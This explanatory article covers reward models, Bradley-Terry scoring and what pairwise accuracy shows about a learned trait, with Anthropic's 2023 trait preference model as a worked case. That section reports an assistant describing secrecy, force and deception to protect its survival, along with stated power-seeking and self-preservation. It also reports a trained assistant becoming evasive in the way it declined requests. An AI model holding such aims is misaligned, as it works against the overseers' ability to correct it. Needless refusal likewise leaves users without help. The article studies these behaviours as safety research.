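# Pairwise accuracy as evidence that a reward model has learned a trait

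## Reward models, traits and pairwise accuracy

A reward model, which some papers call a preference model, is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, an estimate of how good the response is. Developers of language models use these numbers to steer what their models write. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on training from human feedback gives code for the common design, in which a developer takes an existing language model and adds one layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a score. "Good" usually means whatever human raters, or another language model standing in for them, prefer overall, but the target can be narrower. A developer who wants a model to write with more humility, more warmth or less interest in power can collect comparisons on that property alone, train a reward model on them and select for high scores.

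The usual check on such a model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response labeled as the winner. Guessing gives 50%. A model with 90% accuracy may have learned humility, but the figure measures only how often its scores agree with the labels.

### A trait and a pair

A trait is a property of what a model writes. A response that contains the words "I would like more control over this project" states a desire for power, whatever happens inside the model that wrote it, and a reward model that reads only text has no other evidence. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) builds its profiles of AI agents from their actions and wording, following a long tradition in psychology that treats a person's trait as a summary of what they repeatedly do. One response can show more or less of a trait, but a model has the trait only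 if its responses tend to show it.

One trait developers ask for is admitting uncertainty when it is warranted. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours OpenAI wants from its models. Readers also need this trait. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed people the opening words of an AI's answer to a hard trivia question and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and chose to look it up about 90% of the time when the opening expressed doubt. They also relied on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, so leaving doubt out had much the same effect as claiming to be sure.

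A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label for which one is preferred or, for a trait, which one shows more of it. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Vanuatu?" Response A is "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's Luganville." Response B is "It's Luganville." Both are wrong, because the capital is Port Vila, but A gets the label because only A gives the reader a reason to check.

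If both responses instead give the correct answer, Port Vila, the label should go to B, because a model that can reliably answer correctly doesn't need to hedge. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) gives the full order in which a competent reward model should rank answers: direct and correct, hedged and correct, hedged and wrong, then direct and wrong. A reward model that favored every "I'm not sure" would therefore have learned the wrong thing. The order uses correctness as a stand-in for whether a hedge is warranted, which is only roughly right because a lucky guess deserves a hedge too, but it defines the trait in a way researchers can test.

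General-purpose reward models tend to score hedged answers lower than direct ones, which is one reason to want a dedicated model. When Zhou and colleagues scored bare openings with a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, plain ones averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones averaged −1.86. Two years later, Fein and colleagues tested the same model and four much newer ones. All five scored a direct wrong answer significantly higher than the same answer with a hedge. Adding a hedge to the correct answer also lowered the models' accuracy at picking it over an incorrect one, by 22.6% on average.

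### From comparisons to scores

Labels come as wins and losses, and a reward model has to output a number. The bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and takes the chance that A beats B to be A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Neural networks produce scores that can be negative, so the strength becomes *e* raised to the score, and the formula turns into

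P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score(A) − score(B).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, and d is the score gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1.1 gives about 75%, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 90%. Social scientists use the same model to place texts other than chatbot answers on a scale for one property, and *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) gives the negativity of advertisements as an example. Scoring responses for humility works the same way, except that a neural network extends the scale to texts nobody has compared.

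Training consists of choosing the network's parameters so that the labels come out as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

loss = −ln [ 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) ], where d = score(winner) − score(loser).

The loss is 0.69 when the gap is 0, falls to 0.29 when the labelled winner leads by 1.1, and rises to 1.39 when the winner trails by 1.1. Training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's in proportion to the probability the model gives to the wrong outcome, so it has the most effect on pairs the model ranks in the wrong order and little effect on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

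Training with this loss makes the gap an estimate of how reliably judges would prefer A, not a direct measure of how much more humility A contains. If three in four raters pick A, the loss over their labels is lowest at a gap of 1.1, which predicts a 75% win rate. If every label for a kind of pair favors the same side, as happens when a developer builds pairs so that one side plainly shows the trait, no finite gap is best, and widening the gap keeps lowering the loss for as long as training runs.

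A reward model's score gap can also be much larger than the preference in its training labels. Under the formula, the OpenAssistant model's average scores for plain and hedged openings (4.03 and −1.86) imply that the plain one wins about 99.7% of the time. But in the human comparisons used to train that model, Zhou and colleagues found that annotators chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the openings were fragments and the training data contain whole answers. Still, a large gap is not reliable evidence of a strong human preference.

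The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Zhao (2026) gives a one-line proof in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes none of the predicted probabilities, because the amount cancels in the subtraction. This amount can differ from prompt to prompt, and the training data do not determine it. A score of 2.3 for the hedged answer about Vanuatu is therefore not evidence that the answer is humble, or that it is humbler than an answer about tax law with a score of 1.7.

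### What the accuracy figure counts

Before training, the developer sets some of the preference pairs aside. On these held-out pairs the model has had no chance to memorise the labels. Pairwise accuracy, in the form that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) states for a test set, is then

accuracy = (held-out pairs in which score(winner) > score(loser)) / (all held-out pairs).

Each pair counts as one or zero toward accuracy, so a gap of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as a gap of 10. A model that scores every preferred response 0.01 above the rejected one has perfect accuracy but a loss of 0.688, barely better than the 0.693 of a model that gives every response the same score.

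*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy differently, as agreement with a "ground truth reward", an unknown function that encodes what the developers really want. For a trait such as warranted uncertainty, this function would give the true amount of that trait in each response. The test-set formula uses labels instead. Anyone can compute agreement with the labels, but developers would like to know the agreement with the true trait, and the two are the same only if the labels are right.

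### Three uses of a trait reward

The policy (a term from reinforcement learning) is the language model that a developer trains with the reward, or whose outputs the developer selects with it. A developer can apply a trait reward to the policy in three ways, each of which uses different features of the scores.

One is filtering data, where the developer scores responses to many prompts, keeps the top part and trains the policy on it. Here the arbitrary amount per prompt can cause the wrong responses to be kept. Suppose that on the Vanuatu question the hedged answer scores 1.1 and the plain one 0, and that on a second question, also beyond the model's knowledge, the hedged answer scores 0.6 and the plain one −0.5. Keeping the best two of the four gives both hedged answers. Adding 2 to both scores on the second question changes no comparison within a prompt, but the best two are then the hedged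 and plain answers to that second question.

A reward model with higher pairwise accuracy can also select lower-rated responses outside toy cases. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained matched reward models on helpfulness ratings, with and without a loss term that ties each prompt's average score to its average rating. At the larger of two model sizes, the version without the term had higher pairwise accuracy, 76.1% against 75.3%. But when each version kept its top 30% of responses across all prompts, raters had scored that version's selection 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. The effect is small and concerns helpfulness rather than a trait like humility, but it had the same sign in every matched training run.

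Best-of-n selection avoids this trouble. The policy writes n responses to one prompt, and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Only the order within the prompt matters, as with pairwise accuracy, but the right response has to outscore all its rivals. For this reason, *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that reports both measures, calls best-of-n accuracy the stricter of the two. If a model got each comparison right 75% of the time and its errors were independent (they are not, so this is only a rough guide), it would place the right response above three rivals about 42% of the time.

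In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system of this kind, in which Bradley-Terry reward models built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 guide the training of chat characters meant to be engaging and steerable. In the ideal end point that Zhao derives, each response's original probability is multiplied by e^(score/β) and the results are rescaled to sum to one, where β sets the strength of the drift penalty. The arbitrary amount per prompt cancels again, but the size of the gap between two scores, which pairwise accuracy does not measure, still affects the policy. With β at 1, a gap of 1.1 triples the odds of the hedged answer against the plain one; with β at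 0.1, it multiplies them by about 60,000.

### Three claims behind one figure

A developer who reports 90% accuracy for a humility reward model may be making any of three claims that readers easily confuse: that the model predicts the labels, that its score tracks the trait, or that selecting for high scores yields more of the trait.

Pairwise accuracy is direct evidence for the claim about labels. As with any test score, the strength of that evidence depends on how many pairs the developer held out and how closely they resemble the pairs that matter.

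For the score to track the trait, the labels must also be sound judgments of it, and the reward model must have learned the trait rather than something that accompanies it, such as length or a favourite phrase. A scorer that only counts hedges would reach 100% on held-out pairs that all contain wrong answers, like the first Vanuatu pair. On pairs with answers the responding model reliably gets right, it would pick the hedged response every time and score zero. A developer who tested only on wrong answers would miss this failure. Even a correct label doesn't record why the rater preferred one response. Zhao describes a medical question where the preferred answer is cautious and the rejected one is shorter and omits a vital caveat. The label doesn't show how much the rater cared about caution and how much about brevity, so the reward model has to estimate this from many such cases.

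Even a scorer that tracked the trait perfectly might fail to produce it, because selection can only pick from what the policy writes. If one response in twenty admits doubt where it should, a set of four samples will contain no such response for best-of-4 to select about 81% of the time. A rate that low is plausible, since Zhou and colleagues found that the leading chatbots of 2023 rarely expressed uncertainty unless the prompt asked for it. The policy's outputs may also be quite unlike the test pairs, and Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy can mislead in that case. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since training aims at classifying preferences and the developer wants a better policy.

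Evidence that selection works therefore has to come from the selected outputs, scored by a judge other than the reward model that selected them, because that model's scores will rise whether or not the trait does. *CharacterFlywheel* partly meets this requirement. It trains the policy on one reward model's scores and also computes win rates with a second model that reads both responses together. The second model guards against quirks of the first, but it cannot catch errors in the preference data because both models learned from the same data.

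## A complete example: Anthropic's trait preference model of 2023

In October 2023, Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, which describes how to train a reward model that gives low scores to five unwanted traits. They called it a trait preference model. The traits were stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a tendency to seek risks, and insistence on a self-identity. Anthropic's assistants had shown some of these traits. When the researchers asked one assistant, trained only to be helpful, how it would protect something essential to its survival, its answer included secrecy, force and deception. Kundu and colleagues did not claim that the assistant desired anything, but they studied such statements because the statements could matter once language models choose actions or supervise other models.

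### Labels from written principles

The recipe extends Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022. A language model, instead of human raters, reads two responses and a written principle, then picks the response that fits the principle better. The list of principles is called the "constitution".

Kundu and colleagues started with 44 example questions about the five traits. A pretrained model (one trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant) then wrote almost 20,000 similar questions for each trait, 98,777 in all. Some are directly about the trait, such as "How do you think you could become more powerful?" Others are only slightly related to it, such as a request to explain the saying "no risk, no reward".

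A small assistant with 6.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) then wrote two responses to each question. The researchers took this assistant from early in its reinforcement learning, because more training would have made its responses less varied. If two responses are nearly the same, a label on the pair gives little information about the trait.

The labels came from a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters, called the feedback model. For each pair, it received a multiple-choice prompt containing the question, both responses, a few solved examples and one principle, with (A) and (B) as the possible answers. The researchers recorded the probability it gave each answer and rescaled the two probabilities to sum to one. They had written four principles per trait and drew one at random for each pair, because earlier work at Anthropic had found that mixing principles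 makes the reward model more robust. They then trained a single 175-billion-parameter reward model on the comparisons for all five traits.

These labels are probabilities, where the labels in the basic method are plain wins and losses. If p is the feedback model's probability for response A, the loss for the pair becomes

loss = −p ln P(A beats B) − (1 − p) ln P(B beats A).

This loss is lowest when the score gap equals ln[p / (1 − p)], which is 1.39 for a label of 80% and 0 for a label of 50%. Training therefore moves the two scores closer together on pairs where the feedback model was undecided, and it no longer pushes the gap towards infinity on pairs with a lopsided label.

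The principles also define each trait, but less precisely than the recipe's scale suggests. One of the four principles for power selects for less desire for power and control. The other three select for obedience, enjoyment of other people being in control, and humility together with a wish to avoid unnecessary capabilities. A response that politely turns down power but shows no deference could win under the first principle and lose under the obedience principle.

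The principles for self-identity conflict more obviously. One favours "greater belief in the continuity of identity", while another favours responses that avoid implying that an AI has a persistent identity across time. A third favours responses consistent with the views of Derek Parfit, a philosopher who argued that personal identity matters less than people suppose. The same pair could get opposite labels depending on which principle was used. The reward model learns some average of the four principles, and for self-identity it is hard to say what that average is.

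### A test made of yes/no questions

For the test, Kundu and colleagues used datasets that Perez, Ringer and other researchers, many of them also at Anthropic, had published in 2022 in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Language models wrote the items, which made it easier to cover more than a hundred traits. A typical item gives a statement and asks whether the assistant would say it. In the desire-for-power set, for example, one statement is that the speaker ought to shape politics and the economy to serve its own goals, so "Yes" is the risky answer and "No" is the harmless one.

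Kundu and colleagues report pairwise accuracy on these items, with the harmless answer as the labelled winner, and call it the "harmless response win rate".

Nine datasets were close to the five training traits. They covered desires for power, self-replication, survival, self-identity and not being shut down, along with risk-seeking, discomfort with a lack of power, and two sets about keeping or increasing one's options. Eight had 1,000 items each. The survival set had 953, and some of its items offered more than one risky answer, so guessing would give a win rate of 45% instead of 50%.

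The training pairs were free-form answers, often a paragraph long, while most test pairs were just the words "Yes" and "No". This makes the test harder than one on held-out pairs from the same pipeline, because a reward model can't do well just by recognising the small assistant's usual phrases. It has to connect the answer to the meaning of the statement, so success is some evidence that it tracks the trait as well as the labels. But nobody selects among one-word answers in practice, so the figure doesn't measure how often the reward model would rank two real paragraphs correctly.

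The test labels also came from models. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* that each statement comes with a preference model's confidence value for the accuracy of its label. When they reused the collection and required at least 300 statements in each direction with a confidence of 0.85 or more, only 70 of 133 traits qualified, so some traits evidently have more reliable labels than others. If the models behind the test and the feedback model behind the training labels made the same errors in labelling a trait, the win rate would rise and the test would not reveal the problem.

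Researchers still use these datasets. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tests on 36 of them, including the ones for power-seeking and narcissism.

### What the trait model could do

Kundu and colleagues compared the trait model with two reward models of the same size that Anthropic had trained on human comparisons, one judged for helpfulness alone and the other for helpfulness and harmlessness. The trait model was significantly better than both at scoring the harmless answer higher. It also did better than a reward model trained on ordinary Constitutional AI labels, which concern things like toxic or illegal advice. The comparison models seem to have learned rather little about stated desires for power or survival from general preference data.

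The researchers trained the trait model at five sizes on identical data, and its performance did not improve steadily with size. At 52 billion parameters it handled risk-seeking and desire for power reasonably well but lagged on most of the other traits. At 175 billion it was much better on all of them. The researchers describe this as a "phase transition" and conclude that some of these traits need a very capable model to detect. They trained nothing between the two sizes, so the improvement could be a sudden jump anywhere in that range or a steep but gradual rise.

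The researchers also repeated the whole procedure using models of 6.4, 22 and 175 billion parameters to write the training responses, keeping the questions, principles and feedback model fixed. Surprisingly, the smallest generator consistently gave the best trait model. With the largest generator, the trait model never reached a high win rate at any size, and the jump disappeared.

Their tentative explanation is that a small assistant's two responses often differ in meaning, which gives the feedback model something relevant to judge. Two responses from a large assistant may have much the same meaning but different sentence structures. The feedback model still has to choose between them, so it may choose based on structure, and the reward model may then learn patterns unrelated to the trait. Raising the randomness of the large assistant's sampling made almost no difference, which the researchers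 attributed to the syntax becoming more varied but not the ideas. They did not test the explanation directly. If it is right, a developer can make the labels worse by using a larger assistant to write the responses, even if the principles and the feedback model stay the same.

Kundu and colleagues then tested the trait model on 14 datasets for traits outside the training set, including desires for wealth and popularity and the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The model did reasonably well on all of them, and the researchers called its accuracy on the dark triad "acceptable". They took this as a sign that it had learned general cues of harmful traits.

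A model that generalises from power to psychopathy has not just memorised questions about power. But if it gives a low score to anything a sinister character might say, a high win rate on the desire-for-power set is weak evidence that it measures desire for power in particular. A developer who wanted to reduce that trait without also reducing, say, ambition in fictional characters would need to know whether the model had learned the specific trait or the broader one.

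Some evidence suggests that the trait preference model had not simply become a harm detector. On 500 comparisons in which four crowdworkers had agreed on the less harmful response, larger trait models did worse than smaller ones, even though they did better on the traits. On a broader set of 438 comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the largest trait model did notably worse than the model trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. The trait model had therefore learned something broader than the five traits and different from harmlessness as crowdworkers judge it.

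### Changing only the principles

Kundu and colleagues also asked whether the specific principles were needed at all. They wrote nine general principles, all variations on choosing what is best for humanity, and used them to train two "good-for-humanity" reward models. The first used 97,706 new questions on a wider range of traits. The second used the same questions and responses as the trait model, with new labels. Comparing this second model with the trait model is an unusually clean test because only the principles behind the labels differed.

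Both good-for-humanity models did reasonably well on the nine datasets and nearly matched the trait model on some. They did worst on self-identity, where they preferred the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time. Chance alone would rarely produce a result that far above 50% on 1,000 items, and the researchers count it as a success for the general principles. But anyone who used the score to choose between the two answers would choose wrongly about four times in ten.

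The training and test labels followed different standards, so the win rate here partly measures how far those standards agree. A low win rate need not mean that the models failed to understand the statements. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the link between an AI's self-identity and the good of humanity is tenuous, which seems right. A judge could understand that a statement claims an identity and still see no harm to humanity in it.

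### A preference for "No"

A reward model could do well on a yes/no test just by preferring the word "No", whatever the statement. Several of the principles favor responses that avoid implying that an AI has desires or an identity, so a model trained on such labels might come to prefer denials in general, and therefore "No".

How much this could inflate the win rate depends on how often "No" is the harmless answer. According to Miehling and colleagues, each trait in the persona collection has 500 statements that express the trait and 500 that express its opposite. For example, "No" is the harmless answer to a wish for control, and "Yes" is the harmless answer to a statement about being content without it. A model that always preferred "No" would score about 50%. After training with the good-for-humanity models, some of Anthropic's own assistants answered "No" to nearly every statement in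 these datasets, including ones about immigration and religion, and their answers matched the labels about half the time. Their longer answers showed that they were declining to take a view, not disagreeing.

A blanket preference for "No" cannot produce a high win rate on a balanced set, but it can distort the result. Suppose the statement's meaning adds t to the score gap in favour of the harmless answer, and the word "No" always earns a bonus b. The gap is then t + b when "No" is harmless and t − b when "Yes" is. While b is larger than t, the model gets every "No" item right and every "Yes" item wrong, for a win rate of 50%. Once t exceeds b, the win rate is 100%. Real items vary, so the change would be less abrupt, but a gradual improvement in reading the statements could still look like a sudden jump in accuracy. Nobody has shown that this happened between 52 and 175 billion parameters,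 but because it could have, the jump there doesn't prove that the ability itself appeared suddenly.

By the same arithmetic, the 60% on self-identity could mean 60% on both kinds of item or, if that set is balanced like the others, 100% where "No" is right and 20% where "Yes" is. Kundu and colleagues created the set themselves with the same technique and give one win rate for it. A separate win rate for each harmless answer would distinguish the two cases without further testing.

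Related work on the same datasets suggests that the concern is realistic. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tried to steer chat models towards a trait by adding a fixed vector to their internal activations. They balanced the data so that "Yes" and "No" stood for the trait equally often, but steering still worked much better on some items than on others, and which word stood for the trait often strongly predicted how well it worked. This is only an analogy, because steering a chat model is different from scoring answers with a reward model, but it shows that a model can treat the two words differently even when the data is balanced.

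The survival set is the least exposed to this problem because its answers can be longer than one word. The trait models also did best on this set, despite its lower chance level. That result fits the view that they had learned something about the meaning of the text, but it fits equally well with the simpler view that longer answers resemble the training responses and give a reward model more information.

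### Where the evidence for the trait model stops

The fifth step in the recipe is titled reinforcement learning, but Kundu and colleagues did not use the trait model to train an assistant. They trained three assistants, each with a different reward model: the general good-for-humanity model, a version of it with human helpfulness comparisons added, and a regular Constitutional AI model for helpfulness and harmlessness.

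Outputs provide evidence for the good-for-humanity models. Both assistants trained with them showed significantly less inclination towards power, wealth and survival on multiple-choice tests that did not use a reward model as judge. But the assistant trained without helpfulness data was at its best after about 250 steps and then became evasive, opening many of its responses with "I am not designed to". Adding the helpfulness comparisons prevented this.

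In these experiments, the researchers used the trait model only to score responses. They chose 65 questions that an earlier helpful assistant had repeatedly answered badly and sampled 17 responses to each from every assistant. Scores are comparable only within a prompt, so for each question they set the zero at the score of the same reference response, "I can't help you with that." The good-for-humanity assistants scored well above the others. But the trait model and the good-for-humanity models had learned from the same feedback model and response generator, so any quirk they shared would look like progress.

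Kundu and colleagues also plotted the trait model's average score for the highest-ranked of the 17 responses, which is a form of best-of-n selection. But the same model did the ranking and the scoring, so the plot can't show that the top-ranked response contained less of the trait. The published case for the trait model therefore rests on pairwise comparisons. The model ranks the answers in these datasets well, and there is decent but incomplete evidence that it does so by tracking the traits.

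### Later forms of the same signal

Anthropic soon used a very similar method to train traits it wanted more of, such as curiosity and open-mindedness. It says Claude 3, released in 2024, was its first model to receive "character training". In the company's description, quoted by Willison (2024), Claude writes messages relevant to a trait, produces several responses in line with its list of traits, and ranks them by how well they fit. A preference model then learns from the rankings. Because the same model writes and ranks the responses, a mistaken idea of a trait would affect both the responses and the labels. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, quotes Anthropic as saying that researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour, which is the kind of evidence that the 2023 trait model lacked. He adds that most such work at the leading labs remained unpublished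 as of mid-2026.

Published work has since moved beyond separate reward models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. *Open Character Training* (2025) uses DPO with preferred responses from a teacher model whose instructions include the list of traits. According to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, these traits are written as descriptions beginning "I am", whereas Anthropic wrote its principles as instructions for choosing a response. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) adds a trait term to the DPO loss, computed from how strongly each response activates an internal direction associated with the trait.

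DPO also has a pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which training has raised the probability of the preferred response by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. It depends on the labels just as a reward model's accuracy does. Reinforcement learning can also be done without preference pairs. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded responses under written criteria for each trait and reported a held-out trait score of 0.607, against 0.406 for a comparison model. How large a difference in the trait this represents depends on how well the criteria describe the trait and how accurately responses are graded against them.

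## What a held-out accuracy figure measures

If a humility reward model ranks 80% of its held-out pairs correctly, the other 20% are not necessarily due to flaws in the model, because some labels may be wrong and some pairs may be too close for anyone to rank reliably. The 80% is also an estimate, since another set of test pairs would have given a slightly different figure.

### Sampling error

If the n test pairs are independent random draws, the usual 95% margin of error around a measured accuracy p is

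margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n].

An accuracy of 80% on 500 pairs has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the accuracy on all pairs of that kind probably lies between 76.5% and 83.5%. With 100 pairs, the margin would be 7.8 points. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 72.8% accuracy on 291 pairs for a reward model that predicts when people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. The margin there is about 5 points.

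Pairs that share a prompt are usually not independent, because an error in how the model processes a prompt will probably cause it to misrank several of the responses. If each prompt supplies m pairs, and ρ is the correlation between the model's successes on two pairs from the same prompt, the margin of error grows by a factor of √[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. With 500 pairs from 100 prompts and ρ at 0.3, the margin is 5.2 points, the same as for 227 independent pairs. A developer who doesn't know ρ can estimate the margin by resampling whole prompts many times and measuring how much the accuracy varies.

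Two reward models are easier to compare when both are tested on the same pairs. If their accuracies are similar and exactly one of them is correct on 10% of 500 shared pairs, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about 2.8 points. With a separate set of 500 pairs for each model, it would be about 5 points.

### Random errors in the labels

More pairs shrink the margin but do nothing about wrong labels. Suppose the reward model ranks a share a of the pairs correctly, and a share e of the labels are wrong at random. The model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so

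measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With a at 95% and e at 20%, the measured accuracy is 77%. Even a perfect model would reach only 80%.

A developer who knows the label error rate e can calculate the true accuracy as a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e), but small errors in e change the result a lot. A measured accuracy of 77% implies a true accuracy of 89% if e is 15%, 95% if e is 20%, and an impossible 104% if e is 25%.

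Repeated labels give an estimate of the label error rate, e, because two labels with independent errors agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time, which implies an e of 20%. This estimate is rough because there were only ten participants and the scale included "about the same", so some of the changes may have been switches to a tie rather than reversals. *TripScore* (2025), a scoring method for AI travel plans, applies the same correction to judgments with three possible answers. Its annotators agreed with one another about 72% of the time. The scorer agreed with them 60.3% of the time, and the correction gives an estimated 68.9% agreement with the truth.

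A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two experts agree, because two fallible experts agree with each other less often than either agrees with the truth. Researchers sometimes treat that agreement rate as the highest accuracy a model could reach. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 comparisons between research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper calls this a "practical upper bound" and concludes that its own model, at 65.68%, has closed most of the gap. If each expert errs at random on about 17% of pairs, two of them agree on 71.4%, and a perfect model would match one expert's labels on 83% and the majority of three on 92%. The limit is 71.4% only if every disagreement comes from pairs on which the experts are effectively guessing. The actual limit is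 probably between these extremes, so the model may have much more room to improve than the paper suggests.

*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic designers' preferences, distinguishes human performance from the limit on a model's accuracy. Five designers judged each pair, and a randomly chosen designer agreed with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. A model can beat that figure by choosing consistently on close pairs where an individual designer would waver. But *TASTE* treats accuracy above 78% as suspect, because it is more likely to come from test data leaking into training or from faulty labels.

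### Errors the labellers share

The formula for random errors fails if the reward model has learned the labellers' mistakes. Suppose labellers wrongly prefer the confident answer to the hedged one on 20% of pairs, and label the rest correctly. A reward model that ranked every pair by the true trait would score 80% on held-out pairs. A model that copied the labellers would score 100%, though it would rank a fifth of the pairs wrongly. A developer who chose between them by held-out accuracy would pick the worse model, and collecting more labels from the same people wouldn't help.

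Human votes show some evidence of such a bias. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* analyses 50,769 votes, collected up to June 2026, in which people chatted with two anonymous models and picked a winner. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, had an AI judge score each conversation for properties such as flattery and how well the model's confidence matched its grounds. After Prolific adjusted for each model's overall strength, scoring one standard deviation higher than the opponent on matching confidence to grounds multiplied a model's odds of winning by 0.91. In an otherwise even contest, that lowers its chance of winning from 50% to 47.6%. The same advantage in flattery raised the chance to about 52.8%.

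These effects are small, but averaging more votes does not remove them, because they always bias the votes in the same direction. They are also consistent with the penalty on hedged answers that Fein and colleagues found in reward models. The voters were choosing the model they liked better, so they were not wrong about anything they were asked. Their votes become faulty labels only if a developer treats them as judgments of how much uncertainty was warranted.

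Errors in inconsistent labels may not be purely random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request about sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a nearly equivalent one. Raters who contradicted themselves less often than the median gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room to contradict himself. Still, these errors are hard to treat as noise that cancels out.

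Asking people the same question twice also fails to detect misreadings that they apply consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". A rater who always takes humility to mean apologising a lot would also give the same answer both times.

Agreement among AI judges has the same weakness. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used four language models to label 2,400 answers to legal questions. The models agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer gave a reply or abstained, but their agreement would be just as high if they all applied the same wrong standard for when to abstain. On whether the source documents supported an answer, pairs of judges agreed 84.3% of the time. However, 86% of the answers were labelled "fully supported", so two judges assigning that label at random at the same rate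 would agree at least 74% of the time.

Comparing AI labels with human ones is a better check, though people make mistakes too. For *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 label the responses and then asked people to judge a sample of the pairs. The human choices matched GPT-4's on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. Human labellers usually agree with one another 70–80% of the time, according to the paper, so GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agree with each other.

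### How well anyone can predict people's choices

Prolific also tried to predict its voters' choices from the conversations, using length, structure, hedging, flattery and an AI judge's quality scores, but accuracy never exceeded about 66%. Numerical summaries of what the conversations were about did worse, at 59%. An AI judge that read both conversations side by side changed the result by only about a point, even with access to the voter's past reasoning. Prolific then had a language model explain votes whose outcomes it had seen, turned the explanations into new features, and scored the conversations on them with the winner hidden. Adding these features lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, so the explanations were mostly rationalisation.

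It is unclear whether 66% is a limit on people's consistency or on Prolific's methods. Prolific doesn't claim that the other 34% is noise, and it had not yet asked the same people to repeat the same comparisons. It reports that one underlying factor explains 65% of the variance in its voters' ratings, and suggests that the closeness to 66% is probably not a coincidence. The similarity is weak evidence, because a share of variance and a share of correct predictions are different quantities.

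Other results also suggest caution about declaring a limit. *Preference learning in shades of gray* tested ten models on Anthropic's public comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. With text alone, none reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74 (this measures how well scores separate preferred from rejected responses, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation). Adding response length, signs of refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt as inputs raised the best score to 0.84. The labels were therefore more predictable than the ten models' similar scores on text alone would have suggested.

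A narrow trait may be easier to label than overall preference, especially if labellers can check it against facts. The experts who compared research reports agreed more on law and regulation (kappa 0.50) than on the arts (kappa 0.35). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. By that analogy, warranted uncertainty should get more consistent labels than warmth, but a developer would need to measure labeller agreement on the specific trait.

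### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Much of the difficulty in predicting the Prolific comparisons came from close contests. Pairs with a clear winner had more than twice the measured difference in quality and were easy to predict. In a simple model, accuracy depends strongly on which pairs are chosen.

Suppose a reward model's score equals the amount of the trait in a response plus random noise with standard deviation s. For two responses that differ by g in the trait, the score gap is g plus the difference between two noise terms, which has standard deviation s√2. The model ranks the pair correctly when this total is above zero, so

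accuracy = Φ(g / (s√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With s = 1, accuracy is 92% at a trait gap of 2, 76% at a gap of 1 and 64% at a gap of 0.5. The reward model is the same in all three cases.

Contrastive pairs, in which one response clearly shows the trait and the other clearly does not, therefore flatter a reward model. A developer can make them cheaply by telling one model to write a humble answer and then an arrogant one. Ordinary pairs, which are random samples from the policy, usually have much smaller gaps. If the trait varies across the policy's responses to a prompt with standard deviation t, and follows a normal distribution, the average accuracy on ordinary pairs is

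accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(t / s) / π,

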